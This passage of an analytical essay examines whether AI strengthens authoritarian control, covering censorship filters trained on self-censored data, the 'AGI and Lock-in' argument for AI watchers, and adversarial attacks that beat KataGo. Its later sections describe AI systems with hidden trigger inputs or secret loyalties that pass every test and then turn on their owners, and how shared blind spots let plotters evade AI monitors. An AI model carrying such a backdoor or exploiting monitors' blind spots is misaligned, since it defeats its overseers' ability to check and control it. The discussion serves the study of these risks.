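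The regime can also raise the threshold. The table shows the effect on two tests, assuming that the risk scores of opponents and of other people follow bell curves of equal width. The better test is the one described above. The weaker test classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly when set to be equally accurate for both.

| Harmless people flagged | Opponents caught by the better test | Opponents caught by the weaker test |
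|---|---|---|
| 59,000 | nearly 100 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 59 |
| 100 | 82 | 12 |
| 1 | 46 | 1 |

A regime that can tolerate missing 18 opponents needs to bother only 100 harmless people with the better test, whereas the weaker test catches only 12 opponents for the same number of false alarms. Better AI can therefore greatly reduce errors if it separates the two groups more clearly, although there is always some trade-off between missed opponents and false alarms. The 99 per cent figure is probably too high for predicting who will cause trouble, since people who have never protested may not yet know that they will.

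How many false alarms a regime will accept depends on how bad it considers them. If it considers missing an opponent k times as bad as acting against a harmless person, its best policy is to act against anyone whose probability of being an opponent exceeds 1/(k + 1). One positive result from the better test raises that probability to about 1 per cent. A regime that considers a missed opponent a thousand times worse than a false alarm would therefore act against all 10,098 people who test positive. It might well take that view when acting means deleting a post, but it is less likely to when acting means mass detention.

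Two studies of China cast some doubt on the idea that surveillance mainly produces backlash. Xu Xu compared changes in counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Xu argues that better information lets rulers target their opponents instead of buying off the whole population. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of government purchases with data on unrest. They found that local unrest led to more purchases of face recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

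If false alarms usually created more anger than the technology suppressed, unrest should have increased after the purchases. But face recognition is especially useful for identifying people the police already want, a task Anastasopoulos and Lian concede AI does well. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a general claim that AI control backfires than against their narrower claim about prediction.

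These numbers would be the same even if none of the 100 opponents adapted their behavior to the test. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. It limits detection, but it doesn't give a dissident a way to avoid being detected.

### Distorted reports

Officials also distort data, even when dissidents do nothing. Beijing judges local officials partly by how stable their areas are, so they have a reason to leave incidents out of their reports when it wants calm and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may also overstate the systems' accuracy. The red codes given to the bank depositors in Henan are an extreme case of officials distorting data, and a more accurate test of infection risk would not have prevented them.

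Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, recalls making a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace. They were replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested that machine learning could turn the concentration of information from a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships into a decisive advantage. They answered that autocracies produce bad data and lack the open criticism that would correct a biased system. Farrell describes their arguments as plausibility claims, not tested results.

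Distortion probably matters most where information, such as counts of protests and petitions, reaches the centre through people whose careers depend on it. A social network's filter processes the posts themselves, which a county official can't easily falsify, although the people who write them can still choose what to say.

### Training a filter on cautious people

Only one of the four claims, that citizens change their behaviour, concerns an adaptive opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian relate it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. If police treat a phone's presence at a protest as a sign of dissent, protesters will leave their phones at home.

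People can adapt by disguising what they say or by not saying it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and found both self-censorship and various strategies for evading the censors. Disguise can get a message past the current filter, and even silence, which gets no message through, deprives the next filter of examples.

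The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this lack of examples the "authoritarian data problem". He argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that citizens' caution removes useful information from the data on which a regime trains its AI, so greater repression makes the AI perform worse. Yang tested this with an experiment and data on censorship in China. According to Farrell, the test used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's own model for scoring posts' political sensitivity, so it was close to the methods real censors use.

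Yang found that the AI's accuracy in censorship fell as prior repression increased. The fall was larger in political crises, when "people reveal their true preferences", according to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). A filter trained in quiet times is trained mostly on what people dared to write then. In a crisis, many people write things they had kept to themselves, so the filter's training is least relevant when the censor most needs it to work.

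More posts of the same kind hardly helped. Suppose a million posts from cautious users contain 200 mild complaints about local officials and no calls for the leader to resign. Ten million such posts would contain about 2,000 mild complaints and still no calls for resignation. The filter would get better at recognising mild complaints, which it already recognises fairly well, but would still have no training on calls for resignation.

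Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, because these contained the kind of political language that people avoided on Chinese networks. But Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, says in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that in simulations, outside data did not offset the constraint that politically biased data imposes.

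These accounts are compatible if foreign data makes up for part of the loss. Farrell also says the improvement was limited, since uncensored conversation abroad differs from what people in China would say if they were free to speak. Yang says that more data does not easily fix the problem, but that the free world can help improve a regime's censorship. The best reading is that foreign data improves the filter substantially, so a censor would still want it, even though the filter would be better if it were trained on what people in China would say freely.

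Censorship also affects the general-purpose language tools on which filters may be built. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which represent each word by numbers derived from the words near it, on two Chinese-language encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets of embeddings associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Yang (2024) reports in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries, about twenty times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia.

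China's own rules may make the shortage worse. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025), companies that offer generative AI must use training data from "lawful sources", which excludes material that the authorities have censored or declared illegal. A chatbot made under this rule should have been trained on less dissent than one made abroad. But the rule covers services that generate content, and the censors presumably keep the posts they delete. Those posts are examples of what human reviewers objected to, but they don't include what users were too frightened to write.

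The weakness that Yang found is also hard for a single dissident to exploit. It grows when many people stop being careful at about the same time, and repression makes it difficult for them to know when that will happen. In the formal model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the opposition under a sufficiently repressive regime is as unsure as the ruler about how popular the ruler is.

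### Ideas the filter has never read

Law sees hope in the shortage of data. "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read," he writes, so people have a reason to keep inventing new ways of speaking. Chinese users replace forbidden words with puns, euphemisms and words that sound the same. Outsiders often lack the cultural knowledge to understand these, so Law doubts that a regime could hire foreigners to write realistic training examples.

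One of his examples shows how soon censors may block a new expression. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion surged on Chinese platforms before the censors suppressed it. A WeChat user reported sending a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality" that never arrived. It disappeared from the sender's phone but still showed on the desktop version. Nobody could have trained a filter on jokes about that conversation before it took place, but once the censors had noticed the phrase, they could block it without any training examples.

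Language models weaken Law's claim further. An older filter learned which words were suspicious from posts that people had labelled. A large language model has already been trained on a huge body of general text, including history and fiction, and its operator can describe in ordinary sentences what it should look for. It may recognise that comparing the leader to a hated emperor is an attack, even if nobody has made that comparison before, because its training text included material about the emperor.

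Someone in China has tried to use language models in this way. In 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found a leaked dataset for training a language model to pick out sensitive content. According to AiNews, the dataset's instructions covered posts that use idioms or historical analogies as subtle political criticism. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who examined the data, said that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information significantly more efficient and more finely targeted. The leak is evidence of what the model's makers wanted it to catch, but provides little evidence of how much it caught.

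How well such a model can work depends on the kind of code. If two friends agree privately that "the noodles are cold" means that the police have arrived, a model can't work out the meaning from the sentence, however much it has read. But a private code reaches only people who know about the agreement. A movement needs strangers to understand its slogans, and they have to work out the meaning from what they already know about the language, history and current events. A model that has read about the same things can often do this too, so new wording that can mobilise a crowd is harder to hide than a private code.

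The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 were an ingenious way around this difficulty, because passers-by could understand them from the time and place. A model given the picture, the location and that day's news might also have identified their meaning.

Even a model that understands veiled criticism has to distinguish it from ordinary speech. People quote old proverbs about falling trees and bad harvests for many reasons, and if only one such post in 10,000 is political, a 99 per cent accurate model will flag about a hundred harmless posts for every political one. A censor who accepts that many wrongful deletions will find the model much more useful than one who doesn't. A fair test of a language model on coded speech would therefore count the harmless posts it deletes as well as the coded ones it catches.

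Law expects platforms to keep human reviewers for ambiguous cases, and sees their cost as a weakness. He cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. If the economy weakens, he argues, the state may struggle to pay enough reviewers during a period of unrest. The figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because a state that already spends this much can afford extensive follow-up. Law also describes leaked documents about the censorship technology that China exports, in which human analysts check the AI's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Such analysts can notice ideas that were absent from the model's training data.

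Law also advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples of coded speech from them. But plain posts can be useful to censors too. Yang's filter improved because Twitter users wrote openly about subjects that people in China avoided. Law's advice would therefore make it harder for censors to recognise the coded speech people use in quieter times, but it may help them recognise what frightened people will say in a crisis.

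### Forests and firebreaks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Jean Carlson and John Doyle use physics to give a general account of how a system can become fragile because its designers have prepared it so well for expected trouble. They model a forest as a grid in which each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of squares that still have trees after the fire, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

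If trees are planted at random on a grid and fill more than about 59 per cent of the squares, a connected mass of trees stretches from one side to the other, and a single spark can burn most of it. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can fill far more of the grid by leaving thin lines of empty squares as firebreaks. The best layouts have many small patches of trees where sparks are common and a few very large ones where sparks are rare. This kind of forest has a high yield while sparks land in the usual places, but much of it burns if they start landing in the large patches. Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as "robust, yet fragile".

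A simplified calculation shows how large the difference between patches becomes. Let s be the area of a patch and p the frequency of sparks per unit of area in that part of the forest. The expected loss per unit of area is then p × s, because each spark burns one patch. Firebreaks take up a share of the land equal to c/√s, where c is a constant that depends on their width, so smaller patches need more land for firebreaks. The planner wants to minimise

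p × s + c/√s,

and the minimum occurs when s is proportional to p^(−2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are therefore 100 times as large. If the patches in the busy half of a forest are one square kilometre each, those in the quiet half are 100. A change in the weather that brings sparks to the quiet half will cause fires a hundred times as large as the ones the forest usually has.

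The physicists Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer replied in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002) that this fragility comes largely from what the planner tries to maximise. Carlson and Doyle's planner cares only about the average yield, so accepts a small chance of an enormous fire. A planner who considers a loss twice as large more than twice as bad will build extra firebreaks in the quiet areas. Newman, Girvan and Farmer showed that these firebreaks make disastrous fires much less likely and the forest more robust, though they lower the average yield.

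Making the worst fire much smaller can require little extra land for firebreaks. Suppose the planner counts the harm of a fire as the square of its area, and so minimises p × s² + c/√s. The best s is then proportional to p^(−2/5). If the busy half keeps its patches of one square kilometre, those in the quiet half shrink from 100 square kilometres to about 16, which makes the worst fire about one-sixth as large. With firebreaks 20 metres wide, the share of the quiet half that they occupy rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent.

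Both designs assume that where sparks land does not depend on where the firebreaks are. An arsonist with a map would light the largest patch every time, so the planner would do best to make all the patches the same size. With patches of one square kilometre everywhere, firebreaks would take up 4 per cent of the quiet half, ten times as much as in the original design. This takes more land than preparing for a change in the weather, but the loss is tolerable.

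A censorship system tuned to past dissent resembles the first forest. Its operators concentrate their word lists and reviewers on topics that have caused trouble before, so a protest in an unexpected form can spread widely before it is blocked. But a regime that fears for its survival has good reason to be risk-averse, and can block whole phrases or tighten its thresholds before a sensitive date. The harmless messages it blocks are like the land given up to extra firebreaks. The case for an exploitable target therefore depends heavily on how much false alarms harm the regime. It is strongest for prediction across a whole population, where a false alarm may put an innocent person in detention, and weaker for filtering, where it usually means a missing post.

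Dissidents also have an advantage that the arsonist lacks. The planner has a map of the entire forest and can put firebreaks even in parts where no fire has ever started. Censors have no complete list of the ways people might express dissent, so they can't block them all in advance.

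## The view that a dominant regime can shut the search down

A regime that can't list every way of expressing dissent may still be able to watch the people looking for new ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest argument that this could work, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI. They ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue one set of goals for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

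They conclude that it probably could, but make no claim about how likely anyone is to try. The goals need not be tyrannical, since the same methods could protect a democratic constitution. The argument is useful here because it relies on different defences against accidents than against opponents.

### Surviving accidents

Finnveden and colleagues rely on error-correcting codes and majority voting to protect against hardware faults. Suppose each part errs 1 per cent of the time and three copies of it vote. Each additional pair of copies then cuts the vote's error rate about thirtyfold. A computation 1,000 times as long has 1,000 times as many chances to go wrong, but about four more copies of each part offset this. In general, the number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

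This assumes that faults are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it at once. The institution would therefore keep its software, its AI systems and the means of rebuilding in many places, and replace any copy lost to an earthquake or a fire. Only a disaster that struck the whole world at about the same time could then destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. Machines should do better than people, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide harm by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. An AI institution could run on nuclear power or stored energy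 until the dust cleared.

In a subtler kind of accident, the goals of AI systems may change as they learn on the job. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the change comes from processing data correctly. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them confer. If the drift were random, a majority vote among the systems would cancel most of it.

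### Outnumbering the opponents

None of this would stop people who wanted to bring the institution down, since they could plan to attack all the copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues rely on the institution's power to stop them. They assume that no one can challenge it militarily or economically, that it can build as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and that it wants to stay in control.

The first step of the argument is that such an institution would not need anyone's cooperation. Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could strike, desert or join a coup. Loyal AI systems could do all of these people's work, so Lian's objection that officials may shirk or disobey would no longer apply. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) likewise warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could acquire an AI workforce loyal to them alone.

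People could then harm the institution only by taking some action, and it could watch for that. In the extreme case, it would give each person a separate AI watcher, at least as effective as a loyal human who never looked away. The defence would also adapt, because whenever the institution noticed that it had made a mistake, it could change its methods to make the same mistake less likely.

So many watchers would once have been too expensive. In 2022, eight computer chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. A watcher running on them day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, more than the average income in most countries. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At that rate, the same watcher would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years.

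Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from settling in parts of space beyond its reach. It would have little reason to censor ideas, because people could not act on them. Most of the flaws dissidents now look for would lose their value under such a regime. For example, a slang word that gets past a filter is useful because it may help bring out a crowd or win over a soldier, and neither would endanger a ruler with an army of machines.

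Will MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose goals their makers can choose. A dictator whose population was designed to be loyal would not need to watch it.

### Loyal machines and no rivals

The argument requires AI systems that are *aligned* with the institution, meaning that they competently pursue its goals and fail only by accident. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need only systems of about human ability, and it could ban competing ones, so it could take as long as it liked to examine each design. They are still less certain of this part of their case than of the parts about copying and dominance, and they concede that they can't rule out every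 source of drift. If the problem can't be solved, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, which would do little to help dissidents.

The institution must also have no outside rival. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, internal resistance and the difficulty of replacing a leader. Hitler's empire, which he intended to last a thousand years, fell to foreign armies after twelve. AI might remove all three threats, but a regime would first have to dominate much of the world. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

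That estimate concerns regimes that last for millennia or longer, and a dissident might lose much sooner. MacAskill points out that a single country could set up such institutions within its own borders. He also argues that a government could use a short period of secure power to prepare a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. If the first period lasts ten years, ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years, and the regime has a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all. If every period lasted ten years, the regime's chance of surviving that long would be practically zero.

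No government today meets these conditions. China still relies on human reviewers for censorship and on human police, and it has powerful foreign rivals. The argument is therefore about what a regime might become, and gives little reason to think that today's regimes can stop people from searching for flaws.

### Ten risky steps

The watchers would not have to be perfect. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many actions, each of which could obviously be dangerous. Plotters might have to recruit helpers, find money, obtain materials, build something, test it and move it into place.

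Suppose a plot takes ten steps and the regime has a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, the regime would stop about 65 per cent of such plots.

But the regime has to stop every plot. If 25 groups each tried once and the regime never improved, the chance that at least one would get through all ten steps unnoticed would be about 51 per cent. If the regime learned from each exposed plot, and so raised its chance of noticing a step by two percentage points each time, the chance that any plot would ever succeed would be about 10 per cent, however many groups tried.

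The same arithmetic helps the regime much less with censorship. Posting a coded message takes one step, so the regime has only one chance to notice it. If it noticed 30 per cent of such messages, it would miss the other 70 per cent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can accept this because the regime they describe doesn't need to censor, unlike a present-day regime that relies on human soldiers and officials.

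### One flaw that hides every step

The figure of 2.8 per cent depends on the steps being independent, just as the estimate for three voting machines did. If the watchers all have the same blind spot, so that they notice either every step of a plot or none, the plot succeeds 70 per cent of the time, even though each step still has a 30 per cent chance of being noticed.

A less extreme case is probably more realistic. Suppose that 5 per cent of groups have found a flaw that hides everything they do, while the others run a 30 per cent risk of exposure at each step. About 7.7 per cent of ten-step plots then succeed. With twenty steps, the figure falls only to 5.1 per cent, because extra steps don't expose the groups using the flaw. The regime can't learn from those groups' plots either, because it doesn't notice them.

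Dependence between steps can also help the regime, because each step may leave traces that make the next one look more suspicious. If the chance of being noticed rose by five percentage points per step, from 30 per cent at the first to 75 per cent at the tenth, only about one plot in 2,800 would succeed. The outcome depends on how much the watchers share information and how much they share blind spots, and copies of one AI system are likely to share both.

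The measures against accidents make shared blind spots more likely. If the institution keeps resetting its watchers to one tested state, an input that deceives one of them will deceive them all, and will do so again after the next reset. To learn from an attack, the institution must change that state and test it again. The more it fears drift, the longer it will spend on testing, which gives opponents more time to exploit the flaw.

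Finnveden and colleagues consider failures that all copies share. They suggest that AI systems could test copies of themselves in many simulated situations, and that the institution could redesign any system that failed or keep it away from the inputs that caused the failure. They admit that testers cannot produce some inputs, such as the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to give a certain very large number. It may be that nobody can find these primes, but a computer can check them at once if it is given them. An AI system could therefore behave well in every test and turn against its owners only when someone showed it the primes.

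Whoever built the system is most likely to know these inputs. Davidson and colleagues list hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the main risks of AI-enabled coups. Finnveden and colleagues propose extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for reading a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a sufficiently determined institution could make its AI highly transparent, but they are unsure how well such tools will work.

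Copies of an AI system might also share a vulnerability to an idea. An argument that changed one copy's goals might change the goals of every copy that encountered it, and the institution would then have to censor ideas after all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this unlikely.

Hacking is their main uncertainty about how much control is needed. If power is very centralised, they write, a hack might cause worldwide problems that it couldn't cause in a more decentralised world. This weakens both halves of their argument, because copies on every continent offer no protection against a flaw they all share, and someone who found such a flaw might need to take far fewer risky steps than a conventional plotter. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a related danger to democracies, in which hackers disable or take over enough autonomous weapons at once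 to decide a constitutional crisis. A dictator whose army consisted of such weapons would be at least as vulnerable.

The institution could respond with several unrelated designs, as Castro and Liskov recommended for duplicated machines. It would then have to make sure that each design was loyal, which is the least certain part of the argument. It could also keep people away from powerful computers. Much would depend on whether AI helped attackers find flaws faster than it helped the institution fix them.

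### A regime that searches

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with a regime that already dominates. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) use a mathematical model to examine how a more ordinary regime might learn by trial and error how to silence its citizens.

Each citizen has a desired level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, β, which measures how much the citizen values speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment. The citizen chooses how much dissent, a, to express, up to δ. The regime sets its tolerance τ, its surveillance ν and its severity ψ. It notices an act with probability

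ν + (1 − ν)a,

so stronger dissent is easier to notice. It punishes every act that it notices above the level τ. The punishment, π, is either a flat ψ or ψ(a − τ), which is proportional to the excess.

Each citizen tries to make β(1 − δ + a) − π as large as possible. The regime does the same with

−α × (total dissent) − (total punishment),

where α is how much it dislikes dissent compared with the cost of punishing people.

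Citizens then fall into three types. Suppose that punishment is flat, with a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, and that every citizen has a boldness of 2. People whose desired dissent is 0.2 or less are *compliant*, since they can say all they want without risk. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.5 would gain 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, by speaking freely instead of stopping at 0.2, but the expected punishment is 0.75, so this person is *self-censoring* and stops at 0.2. For someone at 0.9, the gain is 1.4 and the expected punishment is 0.95, so this person is *defiant* and speaks freely.

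Proportional punishment can reverse this pattern if surveillance is imperfect. People with moderate views may say everything they want to, because small offences carry a small risk and a small penalty, while those with the strongest views hold back some of what they think.

Daymude and colleagues prove that, for any population, some policy stops all dissent. Under this policy, the regime tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest citizen. The severity must exceed the largest value of β × δ among the citizens if punishment is flat, or the largest β if it is proportional. Nobody then dissents, so the regime punishes no one and both of its costs are zero, the lowest possible.

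In the model, surveillance uses none of the regime's resources. This omission matters less when punishment is flat, because severe threats can then silence everyone without surveillance. With ν and τ both at zero, the regime still notices an act of size a with probability a. A citizen gains βa by dissenting and expects to lose ψa, so any severity ψ above the largest β silences everyone. With proportional punishment, the expected loss is ψa², and a citizen will always express a little dissent, up to β/(2ψ), however severe the threats. A regime that punishes in proportion therefore needs surveillance to silence everyone completely.

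A more serious problem is that the model has no false alarms, so the regime punishes only people who have exceeded the limit. If a real detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 silent citizens, the regime would inflict its most severe punishment on 1,000 harmless people in every round. The policy would then have a downside that it lacks in the model, and that downside would grow with the severity of the punishment. Silence would also protect people less, so they would have less reason to keep silent.

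### Tightening by small steps

A real regime doesn't know how bold its citizens are, so Daymude and colleagues simulated one that starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it by trial and error. In each round, the regime makes a small random change to one of its three settings and keeps the change only if its total cost does not rise. Each simulation had 100,000 citizens. Most had little desire to dissent and little boldness, and a few had a great deal.

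In one run, average boldness was 2 and the regime used flat punishment. It began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it. It relaxed until, at about round 250, it tolerated all dissent. Then it gradually reduced its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity. The strongest dissenters moderated their dissent a little at first to stay within what the regime tolerated, then more as tolerance fell. The boldest held out, so punishment peaked at about round 750, but they too fell silent as the penalties grew. By round 5,000 the regime had suppressed nearly all dissent.

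With an average boldness of 8, the regime did not find a silencing policy in 5,000 rounds and kept tolerating almost everything. Each small increase in severity or surveillance gave it more people to punish but deterred few of them, so it kept reversing the change. With proportional punishment, the outcome switched from suppression to tolerance at an average boldness of about 1.2. The researchers were surprised that even small amounts of boldness are very effective at delaying self-censorship, according to Stephanie Forrest, quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026).

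A delay could be valuable. Daymude and colleagues assume that a round lasts from days to weeks. 5,000 rounds would take about 14 years at one a day and almost a century at one a week. As a real example, they cite Green Dam, filtering software that China's government planned to introduce in 2009. A public backlash postponed it significantly, though it later reappeared in modified form.

But the policy that silences everyone exists for bold populations too. The simulated regime doesn't find it because it tries only small changes and abandons any that immediately worsens its results. A ruler who had learned from history, or who would accept a few years of worse results, could go straight to harsh threats and heavy surveillance. The simulations therefore show that boldness can protect people from a regime that tightens control gradually, but they provide little evidence about one that seizes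 power and cracks down immediately.

### Citizens who never change

The citizens in the model adjust what they say to the current policy, but their desires and boldness stay fixed. The same policy therefore always produces the same amount of dissent, so the population is in effect stationary. What the regime learned about a policy in round 100 is still true in round 1,000, which makes trial and error a good method. Daymude and colleagues name the fixed desires and boldness as a limitation and suggest letting both change in future versions.

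Real citizens may become more frightened or angrier after a wave of arrests. The model can't show which, and the Santa Fe Institute notes that the researchers had no data to test it, because nobody can observe what people would have said without any authority over them. The model also leaves out people who support the regime and might inform on others or argue back.

Letting citizens influence one another would not necessarily help the dissidents. In a preliminary analysis, Daymude and colleagues considered citizens who keep moving towards the average desire or boldness of the people they know. Bold people with strong views are rare, so averaging usually pulls them towards the cautious majority unless they are far better connected than everyone else. Real protests sometimes spread from a small minority, so the averaging model probably leaves out something important.

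The citizens also can't choose how to express dissent, only how much to express, so they can't invent a code word, test a filter or tell others what got through. If they could, the regime's earlier trials would go out of date, because surveillance that caught nearly all of last month's dissent might miss most of this month's.

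## Whether a defence that retrains catches up with its attackers

Attackers in experiments with Go programs and network censors can look for a new way past each defence, which the citizens in the model by Daymude and colleagues cannot do. The defender may then retrain on what the attackers found. Defenders usually closed a known flaw quickly and with few resources, but attackers could nearly always find another.

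### A strong player with a hidden flaw

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game ought to favour a defender, because an attacker can make only legal moves and the rules never change. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the experiments began, learned Go by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

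Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It trained against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and could check how that copy would respond to any position. This took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the program still won 36 of 50 games.

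The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring. People had practised against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. That record was little evidence that KataGo could withstand an adversary, because ordinary players had no reason to play that way.

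One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the flaw by studying records of the games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

An earlier opponent had exploited a different flaw by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and that opponent discovered the ring.

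In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, using the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 1,155 days, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a slightly different ring. They thought it plausible that much more training on such positions would eventually make KataGo too expensive to exploit.

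### Three attempts at a lasting defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and none withstood newly trained opponents. They estimate that examining 64 positions before each move is enough for KataGo to play better than any human. KataGo is stronger when it examines more, and all the results below come from higher settings.

As one defence, KataGo's developers had trained it on ring positions for a year by December 2023. A new opponent still won 65 per cent of its games with a ring. Another opponent found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent at a lower setting. The developers added examples of both methods to the training, and by May 2024 the ring opponent won 3 per cent of its games and the other won none. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring opponent, which won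 75 per cent.

That last opponent needed 293 GPU-days of further training, about a quarter of what Wang and colleagues had used after the first patch. Luck may explain part of the difference, since training sometimes gets stuck on a method that is hard to improve. But a second round of patches had not noticeably increased the computation needed to attack KataGo.

Another defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest opponent, and the researchers then trained a new opponent against it. The table shows how much computation each side used.

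| Round | Defender's retraining (GPU-days) | New opponent's training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the opponents it had trained on. But the ninth opponent, which it had not trained on, won 59 per cent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move and 42 per cent when it examined 65,536. Another opponent, trained without access to any of the earlier defenders, won 81 per cent when the defender examined 512 positions but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096, so retraining combined with more look-ahead stopped some attacks.

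The retraining also made the defender worse at ordinary play. The final defender lost 66 per cent of its games against the version of KataGo from which it had started. A censor that retrains heavily on disguised messages may similarly become worse at judging ordinary ones.

KataGo's neural network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new opponent won 78 per cent of games against it. Even the original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent. Castro and Liskov's advice to use different designs would have helped little here, because programs with different networks had the same flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the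 flaw comes from learning by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves as it does.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later combined both types of network in ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet was more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still vulnerable.

### Who pays for the search

One attacker won 81 per cent of games using less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the final defender. The defender's total was about 28,300 GPU-days, more than three-quarters of which went into making KataGo a strong Go player in the first place. If this initial training is left out, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defender over the nine rounds. On average, the already strong program needed about 31 GPU-days to close a known flaw, while finding the next one took about 570.

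The compute used to train the attackers varied widely. In round 4, Tseng and colleagues used about 420 GPU-days on a training schedule they later thought unnecessary. In several other rounds, they stopped training the attackers early to save money, before the attackers could beat the defender at high settings, so a reliable attack would have taken more compute.

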